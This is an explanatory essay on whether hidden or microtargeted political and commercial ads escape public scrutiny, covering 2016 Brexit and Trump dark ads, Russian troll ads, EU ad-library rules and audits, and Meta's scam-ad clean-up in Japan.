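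Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2020), in *Political Advertising Online and Offline*, found that candidates in the American elections of 2018 ran less negative ads on Facebook than on television. If smaller audiences encouraged campaigns to attack their opponents more, we would expect targeted online ads to be more negative. They compared each candidate's ads across the two media, so the result cannot simply reflect different kinds of politicians using different media. They also registered most of their analyses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards. The data covered more than 7,000 candidates, according to The Columbian, though only those who advertised in both places could be compared.

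The Facebook ads were less negative and less focused on issues, but also more partisan. If targeting by itself led candidates to raise more issues, as a simple reading of the 2004 mail suggests, the Facebook ads should have focused more on issues.

The candidates used the two media for different purposes. The Columbian reports that Facebook ads served more to mobilise voters than to persuade them about an issue. Candidates have less need to attack an opponent when they are addressing people who already support them. The Facebook ads also appeared earlier in the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns’ Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* notes that candidates' ads are generally positive early on and become more negative as Election Day approaches. Timing could account for some of the difference in tone.

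Facebook was already putting political ads in its public ad library, where Fowler and colleagues got their data, so the study compares two kinds of ads that outsiders could examine. It shows that a narrow audience need not make campaigning nastier, but it cannot show how the candidates would have behaved if the Facebook ads had stayed hidden.

### Reminding politicians that someone is checking

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, kept the audience and the medium the same and changed how much politicians thought about being caught. They studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a local partner. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators three letters about the damage that a bad rating could do to their reputations and careers. The letters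 included examples of claims rated "pants on fire", PolitiFact's worst rating, and a warning, quoted by Poynter (2013), that lying politicians put their careers at risk, but "only when those lies are exposed".

Another third received letters saying that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, with no mention of fact-checkers or consequences. These letters tested whether legislators would be more careful simply because they knew someone was studying them. The remaining third received nothing. Nyhan and Reifler found no significant difference between these two groups and combined them.

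They then counted the legislators who, between late August and Election Day, received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had a claim questioned in the press.

| Outcome | Warned legislators | All others |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the press | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warning roughly halved the rate of criticism, but this result depends on about six people. Five warned legislators were criticised, compared with about 11 if their rate had matched that of the others. Nyhan and Reifler report a probability of 0.028 that chance alone would produce a reduction at least this large, using a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the figure to 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.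 The reduction in bad PolitiFact ratings was not significant by itself even in the one-sided test.

The outcome also measures criticism rather than the number of false statements, most of which nobody checks. Legislators could have avoided criticism by saying less. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign of this in press coverage, the size of the legislators' websites or the total number of PolitiFact ratings. They could not rule out that the legislators spoke as often as before but made fewer specific claims.

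Later research in Italy suggests that this is a real possibility. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026), a study conducted with a fact-checking organisation, found that politicians made fewer incorrect statements after the organisation publicly corrected them. An earlier version of the paper reported that the effect lasted several weeks but that the number of correct statements did not rise. The politicians tended to replace false claims with silence or with claims that nobody could verify. The evidence comes partly from a small experiment. In the 2023 version that Guriev (2023) discussed in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, the organisation corrected ten politicians over ten weeks and left 45 others uncorrected for comparison.

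Fact-checking can deter politicians from making false claims only if being corrected harms them. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) describes three studies on abortion, a subject on which Americans are deeply divided. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the politicians who had spread the false claims. A politician who expects a fact-check therefore has some reason to avoid a false claim, even on a subject where supporters might be expected to forgive it.

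### Separating visibility from audience and medium

To measure the effect of visibility alone, researchers would have to keep the speaker, the recipients and the medium the same and change only whether outsiders could see the message. None of the comparisons of real campaigns does this.

| Comparison | Recipients | Medium | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | One receiver or two | Same | No outsiders, only a second receiver |
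| Mail and television, 2004 | Different | Different | Much less of the mail |
| Facebook and television, 2018 | Different | Different | Both, since Facebook archived the ads |
| Warned and unwarned legislators, 2012 | Same | Same | The same; only the warning differs |

The laboratory games come closest to isolating the effect of a second listener, but that listener's choices directly changed the sender's earnings, as an investor's or a voter's might. A journalist who finds a misleading ad can hurt the advertiser only indirectly, by telling people whose choices matter to it. The games therefore provide little evidence about how senders behave when outsiders like journalists can see the message.

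The warning letters to legislators are better evidence about how politicians behave. If the letters worked, it was by making exposure seem more likely or more damaging, since legislators' statements were equally public with or without a warning. It is reasonable to infer that politicians would be less careful about messages that no fact-checker could see, but Nyhan and Reifler did not test this. Researchers could test it directly by randomly telling some advertisers that their targeted ads would be made public and others that theirs would not, then comparing the ads' accuracy.

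Together, the studies support the conclusion that people take account of who is listening, and that some politicians become more careful when they expect someone to check their claims. The evidence does not establish that hidden messages are generally more deceptive than public ones, and the Facebook study is a reason not to assume that messages to smaller audiences are more hostile.

### The YouTube children's videos of 2017

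Shared content can also be open to everyone for months before any outsider notices it. In 2017, many YouTube channels carried videos that looked like ordinary children's cartoons but showed familiar characters in violent or frightening scenes. Their makers earned advertising money from views, so they filled the titles with popular search terms to get YouTube's search and recommendation systems to show the videos to children.

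The BBC reported on the videos in March 2017. They drew much wider attention on 4 November, when the New York Times described how some had got past the filters of the YouTube Kids app. Two days later, the writer and artist James Bridle published *Something is wrong on the internet*, an essay arguing that the system that rewarded such videos was at fault as well as the individual makers. The essay linked to many examples, so readers could judge for themselves.

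YouTube announced stricter rules for families on 22 November and said it had closed more than 50 channels in the previous week. That was 18 days after the New York Times article but almost eight months after the BBC report. Several large advertisers, including Mars and Adidas, suspended their advertising at about the same time. Their immediate reason was a related scandal, in which The Times of London found their ads beside videos of children that had attracted sexual comments from adults.

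Visibility did little to deter the people who made the cartoons. Many of them worked through obscure channels and could open another if YouTube closed one, so they had little reputation to lose. YouTube and its advertisers were well known, and they acted once the press had connected them with the videos. The delay also shows that scrutiny depends on outsiders looking at the videos, as well as being able to. The main audience was small children, who are unlikely to report a disturbing cartoon or recognise it as an imitation.

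The clean-up was incomplete. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2020), Papadamou and colleagues simulated a toddler's viewing by starting from searches suitable for small children and following YouTube's recommendations at random. They estimated a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten steps. The predatory comments returned to the news in February 2019, when Disney and Nestlé withdrew advertising over them. YouTube then turned off comments on most videos featuring children, 15 months after the same problem first drove advertisers away.

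## What happened when political ads were shown only to their targets?

Outsiders could not look up Facebook's dark ads, which appeared on no public page, whereas anyone who looked for the YouTube cartoons could find them. Campaigns in Britain and the United States used dark ads in the 2016 votes. In two of the three best-known cases, the public got to see the ads one to two years later, after legislators had obtained them from Facebook. In the third, no complete record has ever been made public.

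### How an unpublished post worked

An organisation's Facebook page has a timeline where visitors can read its posts. On 23 July 2012, Saadati (2012) announced in *New Marketing Tools for Pages* that page managers could now write a post, keep it off the timeline and pay Facebook to show it to an audience they chose. He explained that managers often wanted to advertise something that concerned only part of their audience, such as half-price women's shoes in Bay Area shops.

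At first, Facebook's unpublished posts appeared only in a column on the right of the screen. By early 2013 they could also appear in the news feed, among posts from friends, according to Social Songbird's *Facebook Admins Can Now Create Unpublished Posts On Their Page* (2013). Social Songbird suggested that a car company could show a people carrier to a family man and a roadster to a bachelor.

Rivals and reporters who visited a campaign's Facebook page saw only its published posts. Facebook's software could also list the unpublished ones, but only for people managing the page. To see an unpublished ad, outsiders had to belong to its chosen audience or get a copy from someone who did. Even then they saw only that ad, and did not know how many others there were, who was getting them or what they cost. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues add in *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black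 Americans from voting* that such posts could vanish from recipients' feeds once a campaign stopped paying.

### Vote Leave and the Brexit referendum

Dominic Cummings directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union in the referendum of 23 June 2016. He recalls in *How the Brexit referendum was won* that people constantly asked him about posters. He instead put about 98% of the money into digital advertising, and saved most of it until the end for the ads that had done best in experiments. The 98% seems to cover only advertising, since the campaign also produced about 125 million leaflets.

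According to Cummings, not one report appeared on how Vote Leave spent that 98%, while "a few tactical posters" got a lot of coverage. The campaign hid its digital work from its own board and from the members of Parliament who supported it. This account comes from the winning side, and Cummings warns readers that he kept no diary and has a poor memory.

The ads became public because a House of Commons committee investigating fake news asked Facebook to disclose them, as *Facebook finally hands over Leave campaign Brexit ads* recounts. The DCMS Committee (2018) published them on 26 July 2018, 25 months after the vote. BBC's *Vote Leave's targeted Brexit ads released by Facebook* puts the campaign's spending on targeted Facebook ads at more than £2.7 million. The released files contained 1,433 different messages with over 169 million views in total, an average of about 118,000 each.

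Some of the ads addressed animal lovers or tea drinkers, and it was not always clear that they came from a pro-Brexit campaign. More than 140 mentioned the £350 million a week that Britain supposedly sent to the EU and could spend on the National Health Service (NHS) instead. Other ads suggested spending the money on schools or flood defences. The audiences were not always small. One version of an ad about Barack Obama reached up to a quarter of women over 65.

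The release also showed that Vote Leave's Facebook account had sent out ads for BeLeave, a supposedly separate campaign aimed at younger voters. Nobody could have inferred this from a single ad. A week before the release, the Electoral Commission had ruled that the two campaigns broke the law by working together. Both denied it, but the files appeared to support the ruling.

All sides agreed to suspend national campaigning after the Labour MP Jo Cox was murdered a week before the vote. A press article preserved by News Sniffer reports that, according to Facebook's data, dozens of ads still targeted voters from the following day onwards and reached more than 20 million people. Politicians and friends of Cox reacted with fury, but only two years later, when it was too late to affect the campaign.

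Even this disclosure was incomplete. Facebook said another group, Veterans for Britain, had refused permission to pass on its ads. The files were also easy to misread. The BBC first cited some ads with fewer than 1,000 views as examples of microtargeting, then withdrew the passage after Vote Leave's former chief executive said those ads had never run.

### The Trump campaign and "deterrence"

The Trump campaign let reporters visit its digital office in San Antonio, so the first report on its dark ads appeared before the American election of November 2016. Bloomberg published it twelve days before the vote. Hot Air's *Inside the Trump bunker with 12 days to go* (2016) reproduces an extract in which an unnamed senior official says, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way." The operations were aimed at idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans, all groups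 Hillary Clinton needed to win.

A Trump campaign staff member showed reporters a cartoon built around Clinton's 1996 remark that some young offenders were "super predators". The campaign planned to send it to certain Black voters as a dark ad. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, said that this way "only the people we want to see it, see it". The campaign also planned to discourage people in Miami's Little Haiti from voting by criticising the Clinton Foundation's work in Haiti, according to *Trump's Digital Team Orchestrating "Three Major Voter Suppression Operations"* (Morris, 2016).

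Parscale later denied that the plan was carried out. In Frontline's *Brad Parscale, Trump’s 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy “A Gift”* (2018), he said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that the campaign never targeted African Americans. He did not think it had ever run the "super predator" ad, and said a staff member had made the cartoon after being told to be creative. He also estimated that the campaign had made over 5.9 million ads between the party convention and Election Day, many differing only in tiny details. With that many, even he might not have known about every one.

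In September 2020, Rabkin and colleagues at Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, obtained the campaign's database of almost 200 million Americans. An algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight groups. The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described one group, "Deterrence", as people the campaign hoped would not vote. The Deterrence group included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the population and 61% of the group.

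These labels show whom the campaign wanted to keep at home, but not which ads it sent them. A confidential document from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for the campaign, comes closer to contradicting Parscale. It states that the campaign targeted African Americans with the "Predators video" and spent $55,000 doing so in Georgia alone. Colorlines' *Trump Campaign Used Facebook to Suppress Millions of Black Votes in 2016* reports that Trump's re-election campaign dismissed the Channel 4 report as "fake news".

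No authority has made the campaign or Facebook publish the complete set of ads and audience lists. Outsiders know about them only through an invitation to reporters, a leak and the campaign's own statements. The "super predator" footage aired on television 402 times in October 2016, but outsiders could not see who received it on Facebook or why.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation that posed as groups of ordinary Americans online. In September 2017, Facebook's chief security officer at the time disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017 (Stamos, 2017). Most of the ads did not mention the election or the candidates, according to PBS's *Russian propaganda group purchased ads*. They took up divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, from both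 the left and the right.

Facebook gave the ads to Congress that same month. Silicon Republic reports that it did so because Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, had obtained a search warrant. Members of the House Intelligence Committee showed a sample at a hearing in November 2017, but fewer than 50 were public by the following spring, according to The Washington Times (2018). On 10 May 2018, 18 months after the election, the committee's Democrats released 3,519 files showing the ads, with details of their reach and intended audiences.

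In this case the public could not see who was behind the ads or who was being shown them. A user who saw one could complain about its content, but could not know that it came from Russia or that the same organisation was paying for ads on the opposite side. Showing the ads to everyone would have made that pattern easier to notice, but would not by itself have revealed who was paying.

### Six charges against microtargeting

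Heawood's *Pseudo-public political speech* (2018) gathers the complaints that critics had made by then into six charges:

1. Microtargeting exploits personal data without people's consent.
2. It conceals its true nature, so that users may read a political ad as trustingly as a message from a friend.
3. Nobody can correct its claims in open debate.
4. It can spread lies.
5. It lets a party make incompatible promises to different voters, which leaves the winner without a clear mandate.
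6. It gives foreign organisations a way to mislead voters.

Heawood calls such ads "pseudo-public". They resemble billboards and party broadcasts, which everyone can see, but they reach people as privately as letters or emails. If the charges are right, this mismatch causes the harm, because readers expect someone else to have seen and checked the message.

The 2016 cases support some of the six charges better than others. The Russian ads are a clear example of the last charge. Vote Leave came closest to making incompatible promises when different ads assigned its £350 million to hospitals, schools and flood defences. A government could divide the money among all three, so the ads did not strictly contradict each other. But, as with the Bush campaign's letters in 2004, a voter who saw only one ad could not know about the others.

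### Counter-speech needs a common audience

The third charge bears most directly on public scrutiny. A common argument against banning false political claims is that opponents can answer them, which lawyers call counter-speech. Ann Ravel, a former chair of the US Federal Election Commission, objected that voters need to hear all the ideas and discuss them, and that "with microtargeting, that is not happening". Ellen Weintraub, the commission's chair in 2019, argued in the Washington Post that year that counter-speech works best when a broad public can hear a claim and respond to it.

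Suppose a false claim reaches 50,000 of a state's 5 million voters. An opponent who learns of the claim but doesn't know who received it has to address all 5 million to be sure of reaching those 50,000. The rebuttal would introduce the claim to the other 99%, so the opponent may reasonably decide to say nothing.

Targeting also changes which messages benefit a campaign. In *Engineering the Public* (2014), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that campaigns would use personal data to find out which voters respond to which appeals. Frightening messages win over some people and put off others, so a campaign that must address everyone at once loses some support by using them. If it can identify the people whom fear persuades, it can send those messages only to them.

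Slow Ventures' *Free Speech and Democracy in the Age of Micro-Targeting*, an essay on an investment firm's website, describes the result as mass private speech. People could once say almost anything to a few listeners in a living room, or reach millions from a stage or on television if they accepted that everyone would know what they had said. Microtargeting lets them say almost anything to millions without everyone knowing. The essay also suggests that the 2016 candidates said so little of substance in public because they were saying it in private, but it bases this on rumours and says that it is hard to know.

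### Could a democracy do without public discussion?

In *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, Saunders (2020) asks how much a democracy loses if parties campaign in private. He considers the claim that public discussion is essential to democracy but rejects it based on a thought experiment called Democracy 2.0.

In Democracy 2.0, several parties have equal funding and thoughtful policies, and none of them deceives anyone. All campaigning is online and private. Citizens can question the parties one to one, overseen by a regulator, and they learn from the material how other people think and feel. They then vote in line with their interests and values. Saunders accepts that such a society might lack the shared understanding that comes from citizens talking to each other. He still thinks it would be a democracy, though not an ideal one.

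Real parties have unequal funding and sometimes deceive, and real voters are not always well informed. Saunders therefore concludes that public discussion is an extremely important safeguard, even if it is not strictly necessary. He cares about how healthy the discussion is, and points out that dark ads can increase the amount of discussion while making it worse. If only like-minded people see an ad, their comments may simply confirm each other's prejudices.

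His argument about mixed messages draws on the political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward, who distinguish a mandate to rule (the right to hold office) from a policy mandate (the right to carry out a particular policy that voters endorsed). In their example, a party wins an election after secretly encouraging racists. Half its voters want racist policies, and the other half support it because they believe its policies on race are decent. The party may govern, but it cannot claim that voters endorsed either policy. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that if many people vote on that one issue, the mandate to rule is in doubt as well.

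Saunders does not regard dark ads as a radically new threat. When newspapers were local, candidates who toured by train could tell each town something different, and campaign mail later offered similar privacy. He thinks the difference now is that advertisers know more about each voter.

### The claim on the side of the bus

Heawood himself doubts that the main problem is ads being shown privately. He observes that Vote Leave's £350 million claim, displayed on a campaign bus, could not have been more public. Opponents knew about the claim, had strong reason to reply and could reach the same audience. Bailiwick Express' *Facebook releases details of Leave campaign ads targeted at users* notes that the official statistician called it "misleading". Heawood thinks theוclaim was no less effective for being challenged.

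Cummings's account strengthens the objection. The Treasury's gross figure was slightly above £350 million, but Britain got roughly half of it back. Cummings writes that the campaign sometimes said "we send the EU £350m" to provoke people into argument, and that this worked much better than he had expected. Anyone who disputed the figure also drew attention to how much Britain paid. Cummings believes Leave would probably have lost without the claim, and he quotes the Remain campaign's director of strategy as saying its power "can't be overstated".

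Heawood adds that older media share many of the faults people attribute to microtargeting. Newspapers and broadcasters also profile their audiences and sell them to advertisers, and newspapers can print propaganda that looks like journalism. He suggests that if social media had come first, the arrival of television would have caused at least as much panic. He still considers microtargeting a problem, but thinks it differs from the old problems only in degree. On this view, much of the harm would remain even if every targeted ad were published.

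The bus shows that a common audience is not enough to defeat a misleading claim. The criticism may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many votes the claim would have won if it had gone unanswered. Heawood gives no estimate of this, and the two strategists were judging from their own research and with hindsight.

The example also doesn't cover misconduct that becomes visible only when someone compares ads, dates and accounts. Before the vote, people could hear that the £350 million figure was misleading, but not that ads had apparently continued during the pause in campaigning after Jo Cox's murder, or that Vote Leave's account was sending out BeLeave's ads. The anger in 2018 suggests that news of the ads during the pause would have been embarrassing in the last week of the campaign, though it might not have changed the result.

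People also remain answerable for the claims they make in public. Months after the referendum, Cummings was still defending the £350 million figure and insisting that the campaign's leaders had meant to spend more on the NHS. He did not have to defend the ads aimed at animal lovers, which outsiders had not yet seen.

### Escaping criticism and winning votes

There is good evidence that dark ads escaped much of the criticism they would otherwise have faced. Vote Leave's opponents and the press did not see the full set of its Facebook ads until two years after the referendum, and nobody outside the Trump campaign has ever had a complete list of its ads. But the ads were still partly open to scrutiny, because both campaigns used some of the same messages in public, and so many people saw the ads that a determined reporter could have collected examples from recipients. Cummings remarks on how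 little curiosity there was.

The evidence that the ads changed the results is much weaker. Leave would have lost if about 600,000 people had voted the other way, so many things could have decided the outcome. Cummings, who had reason to credit his own work, denies that Leave won because of the campaign. He thinks the win also depended on public anger over immigration and the financial crisis, and on mistakes by the other side.

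The Russian ads are even less likely to have been decisive. CJR's *Democrats release Facebook ads linked to Russian troll factory* (2018) found most of them innocuous and said it was difficult to see how they could have swayed people. They also cost very little compared with the £44 million the Trump campaign spent on Facebook ads. This assessment does not cover the Russian organisation's unpaid posts.

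The Trump official who boasted of voter suppression told Bloomberg that it would "dramatically affect" Clinton's turnout, but Bloomberg was unsure, according to Morris. Consultants from both parties dismissed Cambridge Analytica's claims to target people by personality, The New York Review of Books reports. Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years, Rabkin and colleagues point out. It might have fallen anyway, since Obama, the first Black president, was no longer running. Researchers would need to know who saw which ad to separate the effect of the ads from other causes, and the campaign and Facebook have never published that information.

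## Did public ad libraries restore scrutiny?

Public ad libraries restored some scrutiny. People can now look up ads that weren't targeted at them, which they could not do with the dark ads of 2016. Researchers and regulators have used the libraries to find misleading or forbidden ads within months instead of years. But platforms leave much of the targeting information out of the libraries, and each platform controls how outsiders can search its own.

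### What an entry contains

An entry in an ad library normally shows the ad, the advertiser's name, the dates it ran and some information about its audience. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the minimum for platforms with over 45 million EU users. The act has applied in full since February 2024. A second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), covers political ads and requires more.

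| What outsiders can learn | Any ad on a very large platform (DSA) | Political ad (Regulation 2024/900) |
|---|---|---|
| The ad itself | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid | Yes | Yes, and who controls the sponsor |
| Amount spent | Not required | For the ad and the wider campaign |
| Source of the money | Not required | Public or private, from inside or outside the EU |
| Reach | Number of people reached | Views and reactions, where technically feasible |
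| Targeting | Main criteria for including or excluding groups | Techniques based on personal data, including any use of AI |
| How long the record lasts | One year after the ad last ran | Seven years after the ad last ran |
| Which individuals saw it | No | No |

The political column combines lists from the law firm Osborne Clarke and The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*.

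The DSA forbids platforms from including personal data about an ad's viewers in their ad libraries. An outsider may therefore learn that an advertiser aimed an ad at women over 65, but not what other ads those women saw or in what order.

Spending figures can be vague even where a library gives them. Meta's library has shown spending on each political ad as a range instead of an exact amount, so the uncertainty grows when the ads are added together. If a campaign ran 1,000 ads and each was listed at $100 to $499, the total could be anything from $100,000 to $499,000.

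The payer's name in an ad library is only as reliable as the platform's checks, and an unverified advertiser could invent one. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reprinted a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. It reports that a customer can buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram with only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birth date. The documents show that verified advertisers supplied 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. Meta spokesman Andy Stone put the share at 70% by late 2025.

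### From a failed bill to European law

The Russian ads of 2016 prompted US Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain to introduce the Honest Ads Act in October 2017. The bill, which did not pass, would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political ads, with a copy of each ad, its price and a description of its audience.

Platforms set up archives anyway. In 2018, Meta introduced its Ad Library and began to require an identity document and a confirmed US address from anyone placing political ads in the US. Google and other competitors soon followed. Meta expected the library to earn it goodwill, according to the documents Reuters saw. Rob Leathern, who oversaw the identity checks, expected the company to extend them to all advertisers, but it has done so only where the law required it.

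When an archive covers only political ads, someone has to decide which ads are political. Edelson and co-authors found that advertisers could easily manipulate their disclosures in Meta's library or avoid the political category altogether (cited in Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, *A Year Under the DSA*, 2026). These problems matter less under the DSA, because Article 39 covers every ad on a very large platform, including ads for bogus investments. But outsiders still learn what an ad cost and where the money came from only if it is classed as political.

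Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, goes beyond disclosure and restricts targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if people supplied it directly and explicitly agreed to this use. They may not target minors or build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Stephenson, Rinceanu and Bovermann (2025) explain in *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU*.

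### Checking the library against what users saw

Benzaamia and colleagues audited the libraries by comparing them with another disclosure the DSA requires. Platforms must also tell each user why they are seeing an ad, usually in a notice headed "Why am I seeing this ad?". If the notice mentions an interest in luxury goods, the public entry for the same ad should mention it too.

The notices came from Who Targets Me, a browser extension that volunteers in Germany had installed. Benzaamia and colleagues sampled 3,500 notices from each of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, covering September 2024 to March 2025, and looked for the same ads in the ad libraries.

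Even finding the ads was difficult. The team searched Meta's library for ads with a valid identification number and found 399 of 438 from Instagram, but only 181 of 351 from Facebook. Google's ad notices and its library have no such number in common, so the team compared video codes and could link only 189 YouTube ads to a single entry. On X, it matched 1,458 of the 2,190 ads whose advertisers appeared in the library.

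A failed match means that someone who complains about an ad may be unable to show an outsider its public record. It does not prove that the platform left the ad out, especially on YouTube.

For the matched ads, the team counted how often a reason in the user's notice had no counterpart in the library.

| Reason in the user's notice | Missing from Google's library | Missing from Meta's library | Missing from X's library |
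|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Age, gender and similar traits | No cases | 0% | 0.4% |
| Interests or behaviour | 42% | 100% | 68% |
| Advertiser's own customer list | 0% (one case) | 100% (five cases) | 93% |
| Similarity to an existing audience | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | No cases | 100% | 68% |

Overall, Google's library omitted 46.5% of the reasons Google gave users for showing them ads, and X's library omitted 28.9% of the reasons X gave. The same calculation gives about 28% for Meta. Meta's figure is low only because most of the reasons in its notices were age, gender or location, which are the only targeting details in its general library. Meta keeps fuller targeting data in a separate dataset that covers only political ads.

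The missing reasons tend to be the ones that matter most for microtargeting. Suppose a lender uploads a list of people who have missed loan payments and shows them an ad for expensive credit. A journalist who found the ad in Meta's library might see that it was aimed at adults in Germany, but nothing in the entry would suggest that the lender had targeted people in financial trouble.

The libraries can also mislead outsiders about who chose the audience. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign and left on the settings that let Google's software find a suitable audience. The only targeting they chose was a location, France, because Google requires one. Google's library then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as criteria the advertiser had chosen. The team could not tell whether Google had used the last two, but the entry was wrong either way because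 the team had not chosen them. The test covered only one campaign.

The team wanted to repeat the test on X, but the platform had still not approved their application for an advertiser account when the study ended, months after they applied. X's library contained detailed targeting terms but didn't label them, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword. Some terms also differed from what users saw. One notice referred to an interest in data centres, while the library entry listed laptop computers and desktops.

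These comparisons show that the two disclosures disagree, but they don't always show which one is wrong. The notices themselves can be incomplete. In another test, Benzaamia and colleagues ran 60 searches on YouTube from four new profiles with different privacy settings. Eleven ads appeared on all four profiles. On the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, the notices listed search terms as a reason for the ads. On the other three, they listed only the time of day and general location. Since the ads were the same and followed the same searches, the search terms had probably played a part each time.

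The Mozilla Foundation had earlier tested twelve major platforms and was just as critical. It found missing data, limited access and tools that worked inconsistently, and concluded that no major platform had an ad library adequate for systematic auditing.

Automation makes the targeting record harder to interpret. In 2017, Facebook's notices gave specific criteria that an advertiser had chosen, such as being aged 25 to 40 and living in Berlin. By 2025, the notices separated the advertiser's choices from Facebook's inferences, which made responsibility clearer, but many of the inferences were broad topics. As platforms take over choosing audiences, even the advertiser may not know why an ad reached a particular group. An advertiser accused of exploiting vulnerable people could truthfully say that it had not selected them.

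### Finding an ad among millions

A complete entry is of little use if people cannot find it. On X, Benzaamia and colleagues could get ad data only in bulk and only by advertiser name. This is enough to check which ads a known company has run, but it makes scams hard to discover because the searcher has to know the scammer's account name first.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, as Chan (2025) reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. The three grounds were X's ad library, its paid blue checkmarks and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. According to the Commission's statement, reprinted by EU Reporter (2025), the library was excessively slow to respond and omitted the content and topic of ads and the legal entity paying for them.

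X disagreed, claiming that its search tool was searchable and reliable and that outsiders could use an API, an interface through which software can retrieve data automatically. The European Commission (2026) addresses these claims in its full decision. The public first saw the decision when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* reports that the Commission itself published the 181-page text months later.

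In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for improving its ad library. X promised better search features, faster responses, more information about each ad and access through an API, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent auditor will check the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have it audited. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points.

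X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation. Platforms have to keep an ad in their libraries for only one year after it last ran. If an ad stopped running when the investigation began, X could lawfully have removed it two years before the deadline for improving the library.

TikTok avoided a fine by agreeing to change its ad library. The Commission had opened an inquiry in 2024 and reached preliminary findings against the library in May 2025. IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations* reports that the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok in December. TikTok agreed to show each ad in full as it appears in users' feeds, including the addresses it links to, and to update the library faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency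 under the Digital Services Act*. The addresses matter because a harmless-looking ad can lead to a fraudulent website.

The law still leaves platforms much room to decide what a searchable library looks like. In November 2026, almost three years after the DSA began to apply in full, the Commission asked researchers, journalists, platforms and advertisers for evidence to help it write technical guidelines. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* gives 2 December as the closing date.

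### How Meta cleaned up its search results

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's ad library for fraudulent investment schemes and false celebrity endorsements, many of them AI-made, to check how well the company was dealing with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all its advertisers, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months, the searches were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and on four consecutive days they found none. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

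According to the documents, the aim was to reduce the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and compiled keyword lists by country to imitate regulators' searches.

Meta also changed the library itself. Searches now show active ads by default, so fraudulent ads that Meta has already blocked do not appear unless the user asks for them. When an ad turns up in a new search, Meta's software checks it again for violations, so outsiders can help remove bad ads by searching for them. Managers had proposed abolishing keyword search, but the company was wary of how regulators would react. Stone said Meta was not considering the proposal.

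Stone called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading, since Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had halved over the past year.

He is right that the deleted ads could no longer harm anyone. But a drop in scams in the search results indicates a similar drop across the platform only if the searches fairly sample all ads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and 1,000 of them contain words that regulators search for. If the platform deletes those 1,000, scams fall by 10%, but regulators see a fall of 100%. Regulators' searches were a useful proxy for the number of scams until Meta began working to improve the results. The drop in user reports is better evidence of a real decline, although the figure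 comes from Meta, which has not shown that the clean-up caused the drop.

Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the clean-up "regulatory theater". In April 2026, a consumer group included the Japanese episode in a lawsuit against Meta in Washington (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*).

Taiwan required identity checks for all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after calculating that the fines could exceed its total profits there. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also introduced its own scanning system and a complaints portal. Some of the harm moved abroad, because when Meta blocked an unverified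 advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in other countries.

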